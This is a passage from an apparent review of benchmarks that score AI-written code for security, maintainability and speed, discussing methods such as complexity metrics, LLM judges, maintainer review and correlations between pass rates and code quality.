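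Larger tasks were harder to get working, but not consistently harder to secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's correct-and-secure rate rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the rate fell for three of the six models, by 1 to 7 points, although they write that it held steady or rose for every model. They suggest that when a model fills in a blank, the surrounding code encourages it to recreate the original, including its flaw, while a model that designs the whole module is freer to choose a safer structure.

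Memorization may contribute to that. The experts read 20 failed attempts per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's published code, including the vulnerability. Contamination can therefore raise a security score if the model memorized the repaired version, or lower it if the model memorized the vulnerable one.

Wu and colleagues also re-ran four models with one added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, GLM-5.3's to 38.2% and Qwen3.8-Max's to 37.6%, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose by only a point. On CWEval, a similar sentence raised the single-attempt rates of 2024 models by at most four points. A good part of the failure in three of the newer models therefore came from their default behavior, and adding the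 reminder may change how models rank.

Some of the researchers work for the Qwen team at Alibaba, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications. That model came third, so any advantage it gained was not enough to put it first.

### The July 2026 re-run on four newer models

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organization, published a study that tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks. The tasks came from two older benchmarks, SusVibes and CyberSecEval, which uses code fragments. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, commissioned and paid for the study. It says that The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions. The main conclusion, that AI-generated code still needs a security review, suits Checkmarx's business.

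Between 83% and 95% of the models' programs worked, compared with 44% to 61% for older models. The published summaries give a security rate of 24% to 36% but define it differently. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* describes it as the share of working code that is secure, while Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes it as the share of all answers that both work and are secure. If Checkmarx's definition is right, the rate for all answers is one to six points lower than the published range. Lagonsin also writes that two thirds to three quarters of working outputs were vulnerable, which fits Checkmarx's definition better. Under either definition, most of the working code had the weakness that the task was designed to expose.

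In one of the two benchmarks, the model with the most working code came last on security, as Kimi-K3 did three months later. A general reminder to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks, much less than the gains Wu and colleagues saw. Having the model list possible threats before writing the code and review it afterwards raised the share of code that was both working and secure to between 47% and 56%.

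The combined range is hard to compare with earlier results because it merges two benchmarks that check security differently. If the re-run relied on CyberSecEval's own analyzer, which has trouble with code fragments, the re-run probably missed some weaknesses.

### Why the levels differ so much

| Benchmark | What the model starts from | Security check | Best correct-and-secure rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
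| CWEval | function name, types, description | attacks | 50.2% | GPT-4o |
| BaxBench | description of a web back end | attacks | about 31% (estimate) | o1 |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | project with code removed, detailed specification | attacks | 25.1% | Claude Fable 5 |
| DualGauge, Python | description only | model judging a trace | 24.3% | GPT-5.4 in Codex |
| SecureVibeBench | existing C or C++ project | attacks | 23.8% | best agent |
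| SusVibes | existing Python project, feature request | tests from the fix | 11.8% | best agent |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the named models, has the highest score. This is more likely because CWEval's tasks are easier than because GPT-4o writes safer code than Claude Fable 5. The three scores between 23.8% and 25.1% come from different models, languages and tests, so they don't confirm one another.

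Results depend on the choice of tasks even within one type of weakness. In Veracode's tests, models avoid SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark the order is reversed, with 24% of working programs safe from SQL injection and 35% safe from cross-site scripting. Veracode's SQL tasks ask for an ordinary lookup, for which a parameterized query is the standard solution. The Last Secure Code Benchmark uses vulnerabilities from real projects and favors those in large projects with long fixes. Its figures come from eight SQL injection vulnerabilities and six cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, so a different selection could change them.

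The prompt mostly affects how often the code works, which limits how often it is both correct and secure. GPT-5 wrote working Python for 39% of DualGauge's bare descriptions, while the much older GPT-4o wrote working code for 81% of CWEval's precisely specified functions. Wu and colleagues' specifications are about 250 lines long for a single function task, and most models wrote working code for about 90% of all the tasks.

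A program fails if it fails any one test, so each extra test gives it another way to fail. If a program has a 90% chance of passing each security test, independently of the others, it passes two tests 81% of the time and seven tests 48% of the time. GPT-5 passed 73% of DualGauge's individual security tests in Python but passed all the tests for a task only 34.5% of the time. The tests can also change between versions of the same benchmark. *DUALGUAGE* (Pathak, 2025) describes an earlier version with 287 tasks, on which the same GPT-5 setting passed 49% of the individual security tests and had a correct-and-secure rate of 6.0%. On the current version, its correct-and-secure rates are between 8.0% and 14.8%.

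None of these scores measures how much AI-written code is insecure in everyday use, because all of the benchmarks select tasks where a security mistake is possible. The scores also miss weaknesses that the tests don't look for. SecureAgentBench, probably an earlier name for SecureVibeBench, runs a static analyzer as well as the attack to catch some of these. The scores are better suited to comparing models that took the same version of one benchmark with the same prompt and harness. The six models in Wu and colleagues' table nearly meet these conditions, but five ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex.

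The scores also can't show whether models write less secure code than people do. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark use code that was originally vulnerable, so the original programmers' correct-and-secure rate on those tasks is zero by design. A fair comparison would need programmers who had never seen the projects to work from the same specifications and be graded by the same tests.

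## Can readability and maintainability be scored?

A timer can show that a program is slow, and a successful attack proves that it is insecure. But how easy code is to read and change depends on the programmers who will work on it later, and few benchmarks have the resources to ask them. Most instead count features of the code or have a language model grade it. A few recent benchmarks rely on the maintainers of real projects, who decide which changes to accept.

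### Counting features of the code

The most widely used count is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function. The shop might have this function for pricing an order:

```
def price(total, member):
    if member:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

To calculate its complexity, draw the function as a diagram with a box for each step and arrows between them. *Breakpoint* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the formula as

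M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of arrows, N is the number of boxes and P is the number of separate diagrams, which is 1 for a single function. The pricing function has three boxes and three arrows, so M = 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. In practice, tools get the same answer by adding 1 to the number of conditions, loops and other decision points. The result would still be 2 if a programmer renamed `total` and `member` to `x1` and `x2`.

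Cyclomatic complexity also ignores nesting. Three conditions in a row score 4, and so do three nested conditions, which are harder to follow. SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to correct this. Each condition adds 1 plus the number of conditions around it, so three in a row score 3 and three nested conditions score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code, in which cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they found it. The results were mixed on whether people understood the code correctly.

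The Maintainability Index combines several counts, and higher values are better. A common version is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L

where L is the number of lines and V is the Halstead volume, the total number of operators and operands in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. Doubling the length of a function without adding new operators, operands or branches lowers the index by about 15 points. Ten extra branches lower it directly by only 2.3, so the index is mostly a measure of length.

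Researchers also count the warnings from linters, which are static analyzers that look for poor style and bad habits. They usually report warnings per thousand lines so that programs don't look worse just for being long. In Kadam's tests, single attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.4 maintainability issues per thousand lines, compared with 29.2 for the weakest of three open models. But padding a program lowers its rate. If a 500-line program has 10 warnings, adding 500 useless lines that trigger no warnings cuts its rate from 20 to 10.

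### What remains after accounting for length

Longer functions tend to have more branches, so a complexity score may add little to a line count. Researchers check this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing the effect of a third. If complexity x, maintenance trouble y and length z have pairwise correlations r, then

partial correlation of x and y = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

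Suppose complexity correlates at 0.48 with trouble and 0.90 with length, and length correlates at 0.50 with trouble. The partial correlation between complexity and trouble, controlling for length, is (0.48 − 0.45) / 0.378, or about 0.08. Length accounts for nearly all of the apparent link.

Something similar happens with real code. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes work by El Emam and colleagues on classes, which are groups of related functions and data. Most standard measures of class design were no longer associated with faults once the researchers controlled for class size. Kadam reports a similar result from the study behind CQBench, a maintainability benchmark. Across 787,562 pairs of functions, one written by a person and the other by AI, complexity measures provided little information after the researchers controlled for size.

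A benchmark that reports complexity without length may only show that one model writes longer functions, though complex code may still be harmful.

The measures can also contradict one another. Kadam reports that in the study that introduced MaintainBench, the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. Multi-agent systems scored well on the index, but their programs became less correct after the requirements changed. Changing the requirements tests maintainability more directly because it shows whether the code can be adapted. It also takes more work, since each task needs a second set of tests.

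### Language models as judges

A language model can consider things that count-based metrics leave out, such as whether a variable's name fits its contents. Researchers give it the code and a scale, sometimes with a rubric defining each grade, then compare its grades with those people gave the same code.

Automated readability scores vary widely in how well they match human ratings. Kadam reports that on a benchmark called CoReEval, language models' readability scores had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. An older statistical model by Scalabrino and colleagues, which doesn't use a language model, reached 0.31 on the Java code. *Back to the Future* (2026) presents a scorer that fits features from language models to human ratings. The scorer's average correlation with human ratings was 0.63,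 compared with about 0.54 for the best competing method.

Disagreement among people explains part of the low scores. In *Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering* (2024), nine people had rated 200 pieces of code from 1 to 5, and their ratings of the same piece typically had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Suppose the true readability of the pieces varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge that knew the true values would still have a correlation of only

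0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.9²) = 0.49

with one person's ratings. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), in which 390 programmers rated 120 AI-written Java methods, cites earlier studies where individual raters had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average rating. Averaging nine people's ratings cuts the error to 0.3, and the highest possible correlation rises to 0.86. A judge that reaches only 0.25 against such an average is therefore mostly wrong for other reasons.

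One likely reason is calibration. The CoReEval judges were general-purpose models, while the scorer from *Back to the Future* had learned from human ratings how much weight to give each feature. Even crude calibration can help. In the study with nine raters, adjusting ChatGPT's grades using a randomly chosen person's ratings made them more accurate. The spread of grades matters too, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 can't correlate highly with anyone's ratings. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that the judges closest to people on software tasks had a balanced spread of scores, as people did. Across the study's three datasets, agreement ranged from near-human to unusable, and the judges generally did worse when they had to choose between two answers.

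The choice of raters also matters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-analyzes Java ratings from CoReEval, which come from nine computer science students who read 124 methods. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found that developers with similar professional backgrounds tend to agree well. A judge could therefore agree with experienced developers but not with students.

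Judges do much better when the difference in readability is large. In *Back to the Future*, researchers made programs harder to read, for example by injecting extra code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the altered version lower than the original in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. This suggests that a judge can be useful for catching bad code even if its ranking of ordinary programs is unreliable.

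Presentation also influences judges. Kadam lists studies in which judges favored answers because of their order, their length, or the fact that the judge had written them. In another study, every judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. Some of this sensitivity is appropriate, because names and comments affect readability. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), nine models' ratings shifted when researchers removed comments or replaced names with obscure ones. But a judge that rewards any comment will also reward useless ones. Judges have also preferred longer explanations of code where developers preferred shorter ones. A model that writes wordy code may benefit from this bias, so some researchers adjust scores for length.

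### Asking for quality

Some benchmarks specify the desired quality in the prompt. RACE adds requirements such as readability to each task and checks whether the model meets them. Kadam reports that, with five requirements at once, almost all models scored near zero on code that was both correct and compliant. In NoFunEval, the model must edit existing code to improve a named quality. Like requests for secure code, these prompts test what a model can do when asked, not what it does by default. Researchers can measure the default by giving models ordinary programming tasks and scoring the results afterwards.

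NoFunEval has another problem, which comes from its scoring. Speed and resource use are hard to measure across different devices, so for those edits the benchmark uses DiffBLEU, a version of the BLEU text comparison that checks how closely the model's changes match a reference edit. For maintainability and security, it uses

edit score = DiffBLEU if CodeQL accepts the edit, otherwise 0

Suppose the shop's customer lookup repeats a block of code in three places. The reference edit moves the block into a new function, while a model replaces the three copies with a loop. The model's edit removes the repetition and passes the CodeQL check, but it shares little text with the reference edit. If its DiffBLEU is 0.2, the model gets 0.2 for a good solution. On the speed tasks, DiffBLEU also has BLEU's other flaw, because a near copy of the reference could score close to 1 even if a small error breaks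 the program.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Maintainers can judge whether code fits their own project. The evaluation organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real contributions. The five models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know which patches people had written.

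METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, and they accepted only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

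The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% figure is based on 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If the true figure is 55%, the model in the example gets 62%, and if it is 81%, the model gets 42%. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected patches for poor style and for not following the project's standards, but also for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem, so the gap partly reflects weak tests. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those of the Claude models.

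Several conditions differed from real code review. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. The fixes were also small, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier, smaller review, METR (2025) used tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of those tasks, and reviewers also checked for missing documentation, poor formatting and hard-to-maintain code.

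### FrontierCode's rubric

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that grades code by maintainers' standards. It comes from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed what they would check in a review and marked some items as blockers, meaning they would not accept a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the items it meets.

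The rubric combines several kinds of checks. Ordinary tests check behavior, and a script checks whether the patch changes only the files it should. Tests that an agent writes must fail on the old code, because otherwise they would not have detected the problem. A language model can adjust the benchmark's tests to fit the names an agent chose, so that correct work isn't rejected as it was in the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified. Another language model grades style and design against the developers' instructions. This is narrower than rating readability from 1 to 5, since a maintainer has already decided what to look for, but the model can still make mistakes.

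In one task, an agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to a particular output, and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the output. The result looked the same to users, but if a programmer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

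FrontierCode has both a score and a pass rate, which is the share of patches that meet every blocker. Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on all 150 tasks. Failed patches count as 0, so the passing patches earned about 93% of the available credit (53.8 / 57.6). Kadam found gaps of 1.25 to 7.59 points between the pass rate and the score for current models. These small gaps don't mean that the models write nearly perfect code, because the blockers already include some design and speed requirements, as the `LOG_WARNING` example shows. The gap covers only the remaining, less important items.

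Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has more blockers and larger tasks than the previous version. It also checks for thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug elsewhere in the code. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The gap between the best and worst of the eight listed models is 28 points, up from 11 on the previous version.

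Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check its grading. Epoch AI also publishes FrontierCode 1.1 scores but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar design, ranked the top two models in the same order. It tested seven models on 100 tasks with weighted criteria and blockers. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pigott tested many of the graders by giving them lazy or deliberately bad patches to reject, along with valid alternative solutions.

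### Code that agents extend themselves

One round of work may not reveal poor maintainability. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that models and people wrote about equally readable code for the same tasks. On tasks from real software, the models' code beat the human version in 51% to 65% of comparisons.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as they extend their own code over several rounds. It has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, or 196 stages in total. For example, an agent might write a tool that searches Python files, then extend it to other languages, and later add automatic corrections. The agent always starts from its own earlier code, without the previous conversation, so it has to build on its early design decisions. The instructions describe only what the program should do, and the agent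 never sees the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that are copies of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity is in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a mass, and erosion is a ratio of masses:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

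Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 12 and four functions of 16 lines with complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 120 / 168, or 0.71. Splitting the large function into two halves with complexities of 6 and 7 lowers erosion to 0. The numerator includes the full mass of a function with complexity 11 but none of the mass of one with complexity 10.

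Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It handled seven options with nearly identical blocks of code, though one shared helper function would have been enough. No agent solved any problem through to the end.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects. They also tried a prompt that lists wordy and over-engineered habits to avoid.

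| Code | Stages with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 with the quality prompt | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 with the quality prompt | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Open-source projects | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

With the prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average open-source project and almost as concise, so part of the difference between agents and people comes from what the agents assume users want. The prompt made the code start out better, but in most cases it still got worse in later stages. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last stages. Passing every test also became rarer, most clearly for GPT-5.5.

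The comparison with human-written code has weaknesses. Orlanski and colleagues based the 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen from agents and on complaints on social media, so the patterns may detect agents' bad habits better than people's. The open-source projects also differ from the benchmark's small tools in size and purpose. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects, but a step in a project's history may be a tiny correction, while each stage of the benchmark adds a feature.

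The scores also don't show that erosion made the agents' later work harder. The share of stages where an agent passed the tests for the main features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost per stage more than doubled, but the later stages may have been harder regardless of the code's quality. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same agent the same late-stage task twice, starting once from its own code and once from a cleaner version that passes the same tests.

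## Do models that pass more tests also write faster, cleaner and safer code?

If the model with the highest pass rate also wrote the fastest, cleanest and safest code, separate scores for those qualities would be unnecessary. Published studies seem to disagree about this. One reports correlations of 0.95 or more between models' pass rates and the security of their code, while two others report correlations below 0.1 between correctness and code quality. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that one score falls as the other rises.) Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies compared different things.

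### Strong and weak models

In October 2026 Kadam published scores for thirteen current models on all four criteria. The correctness test used 155 problems from Codeforces contests held after July 1, 2026, which is later than any training cutoff the models' developers have stated. The correct-and-secure rates came from CWEval and BaxBench, and the speed scores came from EvalPerf. Kadam used SonarQube to count maintainability issues in the models' answers to tasks from RACE and NoFunEval. All scores are for single attempts, averaged over three runs.

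| Model | Contest problems solved | Correct and secure, CWEval | Correct and secure, BaxBench | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | EvalPerf speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 74.9% | 58.5% | 21.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 73.7% | 56.2% | 21.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.8% | 72.8% | 57.4% | 22.6 | 76.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 61.9% | 65.1% | 52.5% | 22.9 | 76.1 |
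| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 61.7% | 62.2% | 44.7% | 24.1 | 78.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5% | 68.7% | 50.7% | 23.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56.6% | 66.4% | 50.9% | 24.1 | 75.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 69.4% | 49.1% | 24.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 51.9% | 56.7% | 43.8% | 24.2 | 78.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 58.4% | 40.4% | 26.1 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 49.5% | 33.0% | 26.5 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 47.3% | 30.2% | 28.9 | 73.4 |
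| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 45.0% | 26.4% | 29.2 | 79.4 |

Models that solved more contest problems also tended to have higher CWEval and BaxBench rates, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97. They tended to have fewer maintainability issues (−0.96) and fewer of the security issues that SonarQube found per thousand lines (−0.97). The correlation with efficiency is only 0.22 on EvalPerf and 0.15 on Mercury. For example, gpt-oss-120b solved the fewest contest problems but has the second-highest speed score.

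Kadam concludes that stronger models write cleaner and safer code by default, but not faster code. "By default" fits CWEval, whose prompts never mention security. It doesn't quite fit the maintainability scores, because the RACE and NoFunEval prompts ask for the quality being measured, so stronger models may score higher because they follow those instructions better.

The result for speed is uncertain because, with only thirteen models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. EvalPerf's tasks are also short, and the models' scores on it differ by only seven points. PerfArena found much larger differences in speed on heavier programs, so pass rates and speed might correlate more strongly on harder tasks.

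On tasks that involve whole projects, models that pass more tests also tend to write faster, cleaner and safer code. The pass rate on DeepSWE correlates with scores on GSO (0.95), SWE-fficiency (0.98) and FrontierCode (0.91), with the correct-and-secure rate on SusVibes (0.97), and negatively with erosion in SlopCodeBench (−0.97).

Kadam, the preprint's sole author, used a language model to extract data from the 628 studies in the review. A second person checked 278 of the extracted entries and disagreed with 58. Those errors affect the review's counts of studies, not the thirteen models' scores, which come from running the benchmarks. On 470 Python tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's programs average 0.09 security issues each, yet 43% of them reportedly have at least one. These figures can't both be right if they count the same issues. The correlations with CWEval and BaxBench don't depend on these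 counts, since both benchmarks run attacks.

### Correct and incorrect programs

Kadam's correlations compare models' average scores. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) instead compares individual programs to check whether the correct ones are also faster and cleaner. It uses 50 problems from contests that Codility, a company that runs programming tests, held between 2011 and 2021. The paper tested Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting, all since superseded. Each model wrote 3,200 Python programs, 64 per problem.

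Correctness is the percentage of ordinary tests that a program passes. Efficiency is the percentage of tests with very large inputs that the program passes within a time limit based on an expert's solution. Quality is a score from CodeScene, a commercial analyzer that checks complexity, nesting, duplication and naming.

| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality | Correlation of correctness with efficiency | Correlation of correctness with quality |
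|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 92.3 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| o4-mini | 95.6 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| All programs together | | | | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The three models rank in the same order on correctness and efficiency, but o4-mini, which is first on both, is last on quality. All three have a median correctness score of 100 because more than half of each model's programs passed every ordinary test. Median efficiency is also 100 for two of the models, but it is 22 for Claude Opus 4. Median correctness alone therefore does not show that Claude's typical program was too slow for large inputs.

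The models' quality scores hardly differ, so by this measure the models that pass more tests can't be writing much cleaner code. The scores may also hide real problems. The average was about 90 out of 100, but CodeScene flagged about two faults per program for every model. In 66% to 75% of each model's programs, it found a function with several separate blocks of nested logic.

Meaden and colleagues then used principal component analysis to check whether the three scores measure different things. The method replaces the scores with components, each a weighted sum of the original scores. The first component captures as much of the variation between programs as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Here the first captured 55.4% of the variation and gave almost equal weight to correctness and efficiency. The second captured 33.1% and was almost entirely quality.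 The third captured 11.4% and was roughly correctness minus efficiency, which they suggest may reflect a trade-off.

This analysis adds little to the correlations. If two of three scores have a correlation of r and the third is unrelated to both, the components always capture

(1 + r)/3, 1/3 and (1 − r)/3

of the variation. For r = 0.655, the unrounded figure for correctness and efficiency, that gives 55.2%, 33.3% and 11.5%, almost exactly the published shares. The third component appears whenever two scores are related but not identical, so it isn't evidence of a trade-off.

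The models wrote each program in response to one of four prompts, which asked for an effective solution, a correct one, an efficient one, or one that was both correct and efficient. The wording made little difference. The prompt for efficient code raised the average efficiency score from 71.0 to 72.4, and average correctness stayed at about 87 with all four prompts. The wording affected Claude Opus 4 most, but its efficiency score was only 33.6 with the correctness prompt and 37.2 with the efficiency prompt, both far below the other models' scores.

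Meaden and colleagues also compared the models' combined correctness and efficiency with 393,150 submissions by people. They place o4-mini at the 98th percentile on average, Gemini at the 96th and Claude at the 77th. These percentiles are rough because the conversion assumes that human scores follow a bell curve, when they are actually bunched near zero, with an average of 23% and a typical median of 9%. The problems had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on solutions to them.

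### Comparing models and comparing programs

Two qualities of code can be related differently across models than across programs by the same model. Similarly, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but each person makes more mistakes when trying to type faster than usual.

A correlation calculated over all programs from several models mixes the two:

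overall r = √(Bx × By) × r between models + √((1 − Bx)(1 − By)) × r within models

Bx and By are the shares of variation in each score that come from differences between the models' averages. The between-model correlation uses only those averages, and the within-model correlation uses each program's distance from its own model's average.

In COMPASS, differences between models account for about 14% of the variation in correctness and 40% of the variation in efficiency. The three models' averages lie almost on a straight line, so the correlation between models is about 1, while the correlation within models is about 0.58. The formula gives an overall correlation of 0.24 (between models) + 0.42 (within models), or 0.66, so more than a third of it comes from Claude Opus 4 being worse on both criteria. For correctness and quality, the correlation is about −0.37 between models and 0.13 within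 them. Differences between models account for only about 3.5% of the variation in quality, so the −0.37 adds little to the overall correlation, which is −0.03 + 0.12, or 0.09. Three models are too few for the −0.37 to be reliable, but a near-zero overall correlation doesn't rule out a relationship between models.

Averages also smooth out much of the variation between individual programs. In Kadam's maintainability tests, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs of about 31 lines with an average of 0.67 issues, while gpt-oss-120b wrote 45 lines with 1.31 issues. That difference is clear over hundreds of programs, but a single program from either model often has one issue or none, so passing its tests is weak evidence of how clean it is.

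### Longer programs

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026; not the EffiBench group) used the static analyzers SonarQube, Pylint and Radon to examine 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench. Models with higher pass rates tended to write longer and more complex programs, which drew more style and refactoring warnings. But across individual programs, those that passed had fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than those that failed, even though the passing programs were longer on average. Some failed programs were probably short because they were incomplete.

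The comparison of models appears to contradict Kadam, who found fewer issues in stronger models' code. One difference is that Kadam counted issues per thousand lines, while Huang and colleagues mainly counted them per program. Hard contest problems need long solutions, which draw more warnings in total. Qwen3-235B's correct programs averaged 5.2 Pylint warnings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34.

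Some differences between models remain after adjusting for code length. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's correct programs had about 130 Pylint warnings per 100 lines, whatever the problem's difficulty. For the other nine models the researchers listed, each the best from its developer, the figure was between 27 and 73.

Comments also affect Maintainability Index scores. On hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct programs have about 39 lines of code and score 67, while DeepSeek-R1's have about 42 lines and score 41. Gemini's programs have 17 lines of comments on average and DeepSeek's have almost none, and Radon's version of the index adds points for comments.

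When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, the results were closer to Kadam's: models with higher pass rates had fewer warnings and better maintainability scores. HumanEval's functions are short, so a stronger model has less need to write a much longer program. Neither benchmark is useful for measuring security, because contest problems and small functions contain almost nothing for an attacker to exploit.

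### Models that are nearly tied

The lowest correlation between correctness and quality comes from a study of C#. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 each solve 85 tasks adapted from HumanEval. Across the 340 programs, the correlation between correctness and a composite quality score was 0.075. They conclude that the two are independent and that pass rates do not indicate quality.

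The tasks were too easy to show whether models that pass more tests also write faster, cleaner and safer code. Only 16 of the 340 programs failed any test, and the models' average correctness ranged from 96.4% to 98.5%. A correlation can't be calculated if every program passes, and with 95% passing, it depends on a handful of failures.

The rankings don't support a strong conclusion either. Ghalandarian and colleagues describe a complete reversal between the rankings by correctness and by quality, but in their results three of the six pairs of models are in the same order on both, which is what chance would produce. GPT-4 was the least correct and had the fastest typical program, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simplest code but had the slowest typical program. These results are a reason not to assume that a model that does well on one measure will do well on the others, but four old models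 on one set of tasks can't establish a general rule.

The same problem affects any comparison of models with similar pass rates. If the underlying relationship stays the same but the models cover a narrower range, the correlation falls from r to

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where u is the narrower group's standard deviation in pass rate divided by the original group's. Kadam's thirteen models include three that solved fewer than 30% of the contest problems. Without them, u is about 0.5, and the formula predicts that the correlation with CWEval will fall from 0.95 to 0.82. The actual figure for the remaining ten models is 0.80.

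For the five models that solved between 55% and 62% of the problems, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.4, but it is −0.85. Kimi K3 solved the fewest contest problems of the five and had the best CWEval score. Each model's score could be off by several points, so five models are too few to show that the order is really reversed. On BaxBench, the correlation for the same five models is only about −0.2.

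### Scores that include correctness

Some scores must rise with the pass rate because of how benchmarks calculate them. A program that gives wrong answers on large inputs fails COMPASS's efficiency tests even if it is fast, so the scoring itself produces some of the correlation between efficiency and correctness. The C# study's quality score includes correctness as one of five equal parts. GPT-4's failed programs scored 17 points lower on quality than its successful ones, which Ghalandarian and colleagues interpret as a collapse in the structure of its code. But the failed programs passed only about half their tests on average, which alone accounts for about 10 of those points.

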